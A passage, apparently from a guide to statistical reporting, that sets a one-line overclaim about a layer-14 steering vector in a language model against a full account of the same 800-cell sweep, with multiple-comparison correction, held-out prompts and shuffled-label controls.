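> Adding our steering vector at layer 14 raised the behaviour from 50% to 66% of prompts (p = 0.0009). The model therefore represents this behaviour in its middle layers.

The second describes the same sweep. The corrected test on the sweep finds no significant effect, but the held-out test uses ten times as many prompts and detects a small one:

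> We tested a steering vector in one model at 800 cells: all 32 layers, five token positions and five strengths (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10). We had earlier tried strength 20 at eight layers and dropped it because most of the text was incoherent. We scored every cell on the same 100 prompts, each from a different template. Before the sweep, we decided to select the cell with the highest rate of the behaviour among those with at least 90% coherent answers. The coherence requirement excluded 46 cells. The selected cell was layer 14, at the last prompt token, with strength 3. Its rate was 0.66, compared with 0.50 without steering. The uncorrected p-value is 0.0009, and a max-statistic permutation test over the 754 eligible cells gives 0.38. On 1,000 new prompts from new templates, steering at this cell raised the rate by 4 percentage points, from 0.50 to 0.54 (95% interval 1 to 7 points, p = 0.007).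 We then rebuilt the vector from five other samples of training examples and repeated the whole search for each. The searches selected layers 11, 14, 14, 19 and 23, with held-out gains of 1 to 6 points. As a control, we tested our vector and 19 vectors built from shuffled labels on a grid of 40 cells that we had fixed in advance. Our vector's best rate there was 0.66, and two of the 19 did at least as well (p = 0.15). One run crashed at layer 31, and we repeated it with the same settings. We conclude that steering at this cell slightly raises the rate of the behaviour in this model on prompts like these. We have not shown that the effect depends on the direction of our vector, or that the model represents the behaviour at layer 14. We have published the result for every prompt in every cell, including the excluded ones.
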